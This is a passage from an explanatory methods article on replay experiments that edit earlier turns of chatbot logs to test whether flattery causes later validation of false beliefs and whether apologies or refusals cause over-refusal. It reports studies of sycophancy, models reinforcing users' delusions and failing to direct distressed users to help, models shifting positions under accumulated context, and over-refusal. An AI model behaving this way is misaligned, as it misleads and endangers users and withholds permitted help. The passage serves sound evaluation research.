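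A better method is to have people label a random sample from each group and adjust the model's rate by the average difference between the human and model labels. Yue and Vance developed a more efficient version, Threadsafe, which uses the model's scores to choose the comments where human labels will help most. A thousand human labels were enough to rule out Haiku's false rise.

For flattery and validation, people should label both turns of each sampled pair, because the model may have mislabelled the flattery too. The analyst also has to decide how much context the labellers may read, since context can change their judgements. In one set of replies, raters who saw the preceding comment called 1.2% toxic, while raters who read the replies alone called 7.2% toxic.

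## What does changing the earlier turn show?

A log contains only one version of each conversation, however accurate its labels are. To find out whether flattery (A) leads to validation of a false belief (V), someone has to remove the flattery and see what the assistant writes next. Nobody can rerun a conversation between two people this way, but anyone with access to a chatbot's model can rerun one of its conversations, because the model responds only to the text and other inputs it receives.

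A replay experiment changes an earlier turn of a logged conversation and then regenerates a later one. For flattery and validation it has five steps:

1. Draw a random sample of conversations in which an assistant turn flatters the user, and cut each one off after the user's next message. Ignore what the assistant wrote after that.
2. Make two copies of each. Leave the flattery in one copy. In the other, replace "You have the eye of a born designer" with a neutral sentence of similar length, such as "The plan shows where each bed goes", and keep the gardening advice.
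3. Have the same model, with the same settings and system prompt, write the next assistant turn 20 times for each copy.
4. Mix all the new turns together and label them blind, so that the labeller can't tell which copy a turn came from.
5. For each conversation, subtract the share of validating turns in the neutral copy from the share in the flattering copy. Then average these differences over all the conversations.

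Both copies have the same topic, the same excited user and the same earlier messages. A common cause present before the flattery therefore affects both equally, even if it is a hidden state nobody labelled. If the flattery changes the model's persona, the measured effect of the flattery includes that change, which is correct because the change is then a link in a cascade.

In the earlier invented log, validation followed 15% of flattering turns and 5% of other turns. Suppose a replay gives 15% with the flattery and 10% without it. Removing the flattery then closes half of the 10-point gap. The other half comes from other differences in the conversations where the assistant flatters.

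The first step matters because chance affects each reply. If the experimenter chose only conversations in which validation had followed the flattery, validation would probably be less common in the new replies even with the flattery left in.

### How many conversations a replay needs

In the simplest design, each conversation goes into only one arm and the model writes one new turn for it. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 15% and 10%, each arm needs

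n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.15 × 0.85 + 0.10 × 0.90) / (0.15 − 0.10)² ≈ 680

independent conversations, or about 1,360 in total.

Using both copies of every conversation greatly reduces the number of conversations needed. Suppose the effect of flattery averages 5 percentage points but varies between conversations with a standard deviation of 15 points. With 20 replies per copy, about 105 conversations are enough. Even with unlimited replies, the experiment would need about 70, because more replies can't show how the effect varies in conversations outside the sample. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) similarly found that precision in a refusal experiment depended mainly on the number of different requests, not on how often each model answered them.

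### Changing what the assistant wrote

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* provides the clearest evidence from edited assistant turns, in an arithmetic experiment that planted errors in the models' earlier answers. The researchers gave models a list of words with a number for each, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. They scored only whether the model had added the new number correctly, so a wrong total did not automatically make the next answer wrong.

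With an error-free history, the largest models were almost perfect at turn 100, so nearly all their lost accuracy came from the planted errors rather than the length of the conversation. This is a direct cascade from one behaviour to more of the same behaviour. The paper relates it to 2023 work by Zhang and colleagues on how hallucinations (confident false statements) snowball.

The cascade did not occur in Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering, even when all their earlier answers were wrong. Their reasoning did not refer back to those answers. A replay of flattery could also give different results with reasoning on and off, so it should use the same setting as the logged conversation.

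Editing also has side effects. When models showed their working, a planted wrong answer no longer matched the working above it. The researchers wrote a program to produce matching working, and the planted errors still reduced accuracy. When they instead deleted the working from earlier turns, the models stopped showing working.

Rewriting a turn to remove flattery might also make it more formal than the model's usual style, and in the replay the model might respond to the formality rather than to the missing praise. One precaution is to rewrite the flattering turn as well, keeping the praise, so that both copies contain edited text. Another is to have the model regenerate the original turn until it produces one without flattery. That version is in the model's own style, but its gardening advice may be different. If both methods give similar results, the editing is unlikely to explain them.

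The experimenter could also add flattery to turns that had none. This measures a different effect, because praise may influence a conversation more when the model would not normally have offered it. A developer who wants to know what training away flattery would achieve should instead remove it from turns where it occurred.

The replay also has to use the system that produced the log, which is harder than it sounds. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) compared ChatGPT's website with the API, the interface for programmers, in 56 conversations of 20 turns with a simulated user. ChatGPT-4o showed nearly twice as much negative behaviour, such as sycophancy and reinforcing delusions, through the API as on the website. With ChatGPT-5, the difference was smaller and in the opposite direction. OpenAI describes the API versions used in the study as a way to test the website's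 models. When the researchers retested the same API version two months later, its behaviour had reversed.

The unedited copies can be used to check whether the new turns were generated under the same conditions as the log. If validation followed 15% of the sampled flattering turns in the log, it should also appear in about 15% of the new turns written after the same flattery. A rate of 4% would suggest that the model, the system prompt or some other input had changed.

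### Letting the user respond

If the experimenter keeps the user's reply fixed, the experiment misses any cascade in which the flattery changes what the user says. The fixed reply can also leave traces of the flattery in the neutral copy. For example, "Thanks, I've always had an eye for these things!" makes little sense after a neutral turn and still indicates that someone praised the user. The experimenter should therefore report results separately for conversations in which the user's reply doesn't respond to the praise.

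To include the user's influence, someone has to write a new reply to the neutral turn. This is usually a simulated user, a second language model with instructions to play the person. The experimenter can then combine each version of the assistant's turn with each version of the user's reply. The percentages below are invented and show how often the next assistant turn contains validation:

| Earlier assistant turn | Reply written after flattery | Reply written after the neutral turn |
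|---|---|---|
| Flattery | 15% | 12% |
| Neutral | 13% | 10% |

Flattery raises validation by 5 points, from 10% to 15%. Changing only the assistant's turn accounts for 2 of these points, and changing only the user's reply accounts for the other 3. A replay that kept the user's logged reply would compare 15% with 13%, and with 680 conversations per arm it would usually fail to detect the 2-point difference.

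There are theoretical reasons to expect some influence through the user. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) uses a mathematical model to argue that agreeable chatbots can lead even perfectly rational users into false beliefs. The model shows that a cascade from flattery to false belief is possible, but not that it is common.

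An invented example shows how agreement could have this effect. A user thinks an idea has a 10% chance of being right and assumes that the chatbot agrees with 90% of right ideas and 30% of wrong ones, so each agreement triples the odds that the idea is right. If the user treats every agreement as independent evidence, the 10% rises to 25%, 50%, 75% and 90% after four agreements. But if the chatbot agrees with everything, its agreement is not evidence that the idea is right. How often this happens in practice depends on how much users overestimate chatbots and how often they check elsewhere.

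*AI Psychosis* (Shimgekar, Gunda and colleagues, 2026) tested in simulation whether a chatbot's replies affect how a user's language develops. It based its simulated users on the posts of Reddit users who wrote often in forums about experiences such as paranoia and hallucinations. Each simulated user had a 34-turn conversation with a chatbot. A classifier scored every message from 0 to 1 by how closely it resembled delusion-related posts.

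In ordinary conversations with GPT-5, the score rose by an average of 0.021 per turn. The researchers then repeated the conversations but told the chatbot the score of the user's latest message before each reply. The score now fell by 0.019 per turn. The two smaller models they tested showed similar reversals. The chatbot became more cautious and elaborated less on the user's ideas.

This manipulation changes the assistant's instructions at every turn rather than altering a single assistant turn. It is good evidence that the chatbot's replies affected the simulated users, because only the instructions differed at the start. It can't show which feature of the replies mattered, since agreement, elaboration and perhaps flattery could all have changed together. The fall may also partly reflect a change of subject, because the classifier was trained on forums about different topics. The researchers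 warn that simulated users simplify real people and that two language models may reinforce each other in ways that a person and a chatbot would not.

The simulations by Aquilina and colleagues changed the user's turns instead, comparing distress with and without a delusion. Both versions of a conversation began with the same untroubled messages. In the last four turns, once the user mentioned self-harm or harming others, the small open model OLMo-3-7B directed the user towards help in 37.2% of its turns when there was no delusion, but in only 8.3% when there was one. When asked to rate the user's distress during these four turns, the models rated it as moderate in at least 88% of turns in both versions, so they were not simply overlooking it.

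The user's delusional messages therefore reduced the help that OLMo offered. They could have done this directly or through the build-up of earlier agreement that Aquilina and colleagues call "narrative debt". Their simulation can't separate the two because the user responded to each reply, so the assistant's earlier turns also differed between the versions.

Researchers could test this idea by stopping each delusional conversation where the user first mentions self-harm, then having the model continue from two copies. One copy would keep the replies in which the assistant accepted the delusion, and the other would replace them with sympathetic replies that didn't. The user's messages would be the same in both. If the model suggested help more often in the second copy, its earlier acceptance of the delusion would be part of the reason it failed to suggest help. Aquilina and colleagues describe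 replaying frozen conversations as a stronger way to compare different instructions to the chatbot, but leave it for future work.

### Changing the whole context

Removing one flattering turn may have no effect if the conversation contains ten others. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* similarly found that replacing a single earlier reply often made no difference in longer tasks. An experimenter can change the whole context instead, but then it is harder to tell which part mattered.

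In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models a question, had them debate or read about the subject, and then asked the question again. After ten rounds of debate about moral dilemmas and potentially unsafe requests, GPT-5 changed its stated position in 54.7% of cases and Claude 4 Sonnet in 24.9%. After reading long political texts, Grok 4 changed its position on 27.2% of political questions. When models researched a subject on the web themselves, which left shorter extracts in the context, they changed their answers in 1.7% to 10.8% of cases.

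These percentages compare answers before and after reading, so they include random variation between answers and any changes that unrelated text of the same length would have caused. But random variation can't explain all of the change, because the models mostly moved towards the politics of the text.

Geng and colleagues also tried to find which part of the text was responsible by hiding up to 200 of the sentences closest in meaning to the question. Across three conservative texts and ten questions, Grok 4 changed its answer in 90% of cases after reading the full texts and in 83% to 90% with sentences hidden. They conclude that a text's overall framing matters more than specific information about the question. A long political book can still make its position obvious without those sentences, just as a conversation can remain flattering after someone removes its most obvious compliment.

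A replay that tests flattery should therefore include a third copy of the conversation in which every flattering turn is made neutral. If removing all the compliments makes validation rarer but removing only one does not, the effect builds up over the conversation.

### Do apologies or refusals lead to over-refusal?

A short search found no replay of flattery and validation, and no experiment on whether an apology (P) makes a later over-refusal (R) more likely. The closest experiment is Jordan's, which tested whether one refusal leads to another.

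Jordan asked nine models for opinions that they sometimes declined to give, such as which institution of a certain kind best fitted an accusation. In one condition, this was the only request. In another, the user first made an extreme request on an unrelated topic, which the model normally refused. Jordan asked each model 60 questions ten times in each condition. Two other models, which did not see the earlier turns, judged whether each response complied.

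After the unrelated refusal, two models complied more often than when they received the question alone. Compliance rose by 16.8 percentage points for Claude Opus 5 and by 10.7 points for Claude Opus 4.5. It fell significantly for five models, by between 11.8 and 30.5 points. Jordan reports the 30.5-point fall for Claude Haiku 4.5, which complied only 29.8% of the time when it received the question alone. Compliance can't fall by more than its starting rate, so the two figures can't both be correct for the same set of conversations.

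The results don't isolate the effect of the refusal, because the user's earlier request changed too. That request demanded a ranking of every institution of a certain kind and an insult for anyone who disagreed, which could make a model more cautious whether or not it refused. Compliance also fell in all nine models, by an average of 17.8 points, when the user first asked a harmless factual question and the model answered it.

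Subtracting one fall from the other would not solve the problem, because only the harmless question was on the same topic as the final question. Jordan notes that the experiment has no condition with a harmless question on an unrelated topic. It is also debatable whether declining to accuse a real institution counts as over-refusal.

Jordan cites a more direct manipulation by Wei and colleagues (2023), who added invented examples of refusals to the context. This made attempts to obtain harmful content less successful, which suggests that refusals in the context can lead to further refusals. However, the experiment concerned requests that a model should refuse.

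There is some evidence that an apology from the assistant makes the user more likely to be hostile in the next message. Zeng, Hasan and He (2026), in *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?*, analysed 721,020 pairs of an assistant turn and the user's next message in LMSYS-Chat-1M. By their main measure, users were hostile after 3.16% of turns with an apology and 1.66% of other turns. After adjusting for features such as length and position, the odds of hostility were 1.56 times as high after an apology. Adjusting for whether the user had already been hostile reduced this ratio to 1.25.

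These results come from observing conversations without changing any turn, so a failed answer could have caused both the apology and the hostility. Zeng and colleagues say that only an experiment could establish the effect. Even if the apologies caused the whole difference, they would add only 1.5 hostile messages per 100. If every one of those messages led to an over-refusal, apologies would add at most 1.5 over-refusals per 100 next turns through this kind of hostility.

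An experiment on apologies and over-refusals should vary the two parts of the earlier turn separately. In this example, the user has just written, "The second link doesn't open. Can you find another?"

| | No apology | Apology |
|---|---|---|
| Request answered | "Thanks for telling me. Here is another link." | "I'm so sorry about that. Here is another link." |
| Request refused | "Thanks for telling me. I can't provide links." | "I'm so sorry about that. I can't provide links." |

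In all four versions, the user then asks how to kill the aphids on their roses. This question makes sense after any of the replies, so the fixed user message gives no sign of the apology or the refusal. The model will refuse more often in the right-hand column if apologies lead to over-refusals, and in the bottom row if earlier refusals do. An increase only in the bottom-right cell would mean an apology matters only when it accompanies a refusal.

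The final question must be one the model sometimes refuses and sometimes answers, because otherwise the earlier turn can make little difference. Such questions are scarce. Jordan took requests that models had refused in public tests, left out the clearly harmful ones, and asked each four more times. Depending on the model, only 1.9% to 15.0% received both answers and refusals. The experimenter would need to screen many requests this way and then measure the refusal rate again in new conversations, since some of the refusals in the screening would have happened by chance.

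In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li and colleagues found that roughly half the models they tested apologised little or not at all when they refused. For those models, an apology in an earlier turn would be unusual text, and any effect might come from its strangeness. It would be better to start with models that apologise without prompting and include some of their own apologies alongside the edited ones.

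To include the user's response, a chatbot provider could run the experiment in the top row of the table with real users. After a broken link, the assistant would give every user a new one and apologise to a random half of them. The provider would then compare the two groups on how often users became hostile and how often the assistant refused a harmless request later in the conversation.
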